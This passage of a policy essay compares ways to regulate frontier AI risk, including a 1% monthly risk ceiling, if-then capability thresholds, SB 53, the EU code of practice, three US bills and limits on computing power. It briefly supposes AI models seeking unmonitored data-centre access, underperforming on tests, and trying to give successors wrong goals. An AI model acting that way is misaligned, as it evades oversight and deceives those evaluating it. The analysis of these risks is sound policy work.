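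A government could also use the system against a company it disliked. If the decision depends on an assessor's judgment, nobody can prove that the judgment was biased. This worry is plausible in the United States. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline in June, as Scribner (2026) describes in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, and ABC News reports that the Pentagon has tried to label the company a security risk. The government may have had good reasons in both cases, but a company with that history would be sensible to prefer rules that give officials less discretion.

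### The comparison with aviation

The AI Futures Project calls its own example threshold, a 1% risk per month for each company, "enormously high" and compares it with a rule for aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" per flight-hour. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, a 1% risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit. The AI accident would also be far worse than a plane crash, because it could permanently disempower or kill everyone.

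The two figures also rest on very different evidence. Aircraft engineers can calculate such a low figure from how often parts fail, but AI companies have no comparable failure rates.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) makes a similar comparison with nuclear power, where operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. It expects AI companies that release early and improve as they go to explain their methods poorly at first and then revise them. It suggests that critics focus on how often a company updates its framework and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. That seems reasonable for a young field. But a 1% legal limit requires mature methods from the start, because a company could lose the right to train its next model over the difference between 0.9% and 1.1%.

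Getting the risk down to 1% a month might be extremely difficult. The AI Futures Project thinks companies may need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than they expected, or if they catch a model trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. The assessors would also need to be confident that companies would follow those plans even when doing so was expensive.

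### Proposals without a risk figure

Amodei proposes federal legislation built on five principles:

- mandatory risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in companies, with access like that of employees;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance;
- pacing the frontier of AI.

The speed limit is based on time rather than an estimate of danger. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days is easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but it would allow a model that is still dangerous on day 91 to work on its successor. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is more flexible. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The delay therefore depends on safety as well as a date, though Anthropic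 decides for itself whether it is satisfied.

Amodei also wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted by Lotz), so that states could go further in most areas. Under his proposal, companies that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and both think liability isn't enough by itself. Its limits are clearest for extinction, since no one would be left to sue.

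The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes an if-then rule in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The proposal responds to the July open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to pace automated research. Fist, Khan and colleagues consider "pacing" too vague to be a policy. Under their rule, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Incentives would then push any company that crosses a threshold to move computing power and staff into serving customers, building applications, making research automation safer or strengthening society's defences.

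An if-then rule avoids one of the hardest parts of a factored estimate. Carlsmith had to guess how likely it was that anyone would build very capable AI by 2070. A regulator who sets a capability threshold can wait to see whether AI reaches it, and only needs to judge how dangerous AI would be if it did. People who disagree about when that will happen can support the same rule, because it requires little of companies until then.

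But the threshold has to be set at the right level, and somebody has to notice when a company crosses it. Fist and colleagues leave the exact levels to "careful analysis". When they wrote in August, the evidence on whether automation was speeding up AI progress was mixed. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that it was, but Epoch AI's independent ones didn't. By November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times. If the government had set the threshold at double the speed, Anthropic would already be close to it.

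Fist and colleagues also recommend 23 preparatory measures that should be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. These measures include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and at least $84 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They looked for measures that wouldn't disadvantage cautious companies or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. This is close to the "no regret" approach of Narayanan and Kapoor.

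### What existing laws and the new bills require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law attaches no percentage to "foreseeable and material" and sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk and what they do about it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. They can comply without estimating p(doom) or multiplying the failure rates of their safeguards.

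The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to calling for a numerical estimate. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely", or as a range of percentages. Each developer then sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. The code doesn't set a common limit like 1% a month or tell developers to multiply the estimates for their safeguards together.

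Allowing estimates in words makes the code easier to follow but makes the estimates hard to compare. One company might call a 5% risk "unlikely" and another might use the same word for 0.01%. A regulator who read both reports could think the companies were equally safe, even though one had accepted 500 times as much risk as the other.

Three competing bills were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

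| Bill | Main sponsor | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations verify safety; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations verify safety; developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer | Government evaluators work inside companies; models must meet federal safety standards; developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

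The original FRONTIER Act from July had Republican backing and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the original bill's Republican co-leader, had not formally joined the revised version by 4 December.

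SAFE is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole dangerous period lasts in the AI Futures Project's example if development continues at full speed.

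Hashim and colleagues don't mention any bill that sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or a formula for combining safeguards. The regulator could still use either. A federal safety standard under SAFE might limit what a model can do or how a company uses it, and might also refer to an estimated risk. Much would depend on the officials who wrote the standards.

### Limiting inputs instead of risk

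Limits on inputs, such as computing power or the age of the models that help with research, are much easier to enforce. Auditors can measure how much computing power went to customers, and two honest auditors should get roughly the same answer. The AI Futures Project also notes that a limit on computing power applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't easily use it to punish one of them. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators would have records to check instead of an opinion.

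Companies would look for ways around the limits. A company required to use 70% of its computing power for customers could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' activity. A company could also produce a large stock of data before a pause and use it when training resumed.

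A limit on the share of computing power that a company can use to make models more capable also weakens over time, because the total keeps growing. Suppose a company cuts that share from 50% to 5%, which is initially a tenfold reduction. If its total computing power quadruples every year, the 5% will be as large as the original 50% after about 20 months. Better algorithms would offset the cut even sooner. To keep development slow, the regulator would have to keep lowering the share, which is one reason the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the limits. Companies might respond by making models underperform on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

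The biggest drawback of input limits is that they treat careful and careless companies alike. Suppose two companies each use 5% of their computing power for capability research. One chooses a design whose reasoning people can read, though it is ten times less efficient, and the other chooses the fastest design available. Both comply, but the careful company falls behind. Under a well-run risk ceiling, the careful company could move faster because its models were safer. A company that caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals would also have a strong reason to stop using that model until it fixed the problem, whereas an input limit would let it continue.

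Input limits also tend to slow development too early. The AI Futures Project expects a constant limit on computing power to add most of the extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak. It would prefer the extra time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger systems can help with alignment research. As in Gan's models, the timing matters less if lessons from weak systems still apply to stronger ones.

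A legislature still needs some estimate of the risk to choose an input limit, because it has no reason to pick 70% over 30% without some idea of how much danger the difference removes. But it can make that choice in public for the whole industry, and the estimate only has to be good enough to set a sensible limit. A risk ceiling requires a new estimate for every company at each assessment, and a small error could decide whether a company can continue.

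Governments could pilot risk assessment before giving it legal force. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting all of its options, starting with a requirement to spend 5–20% of computing power on safety research. In a pilot, several assessors could independently estimate the same company's monthly risk. They could also forecast minor incidents, and the results would show within months whose estimates were reliable. If their risk estimates differed by a factor of ten, a 1% ceiling would be too arbitrary to enforce, but the government could still use the range to decide how strict its input limits should be.
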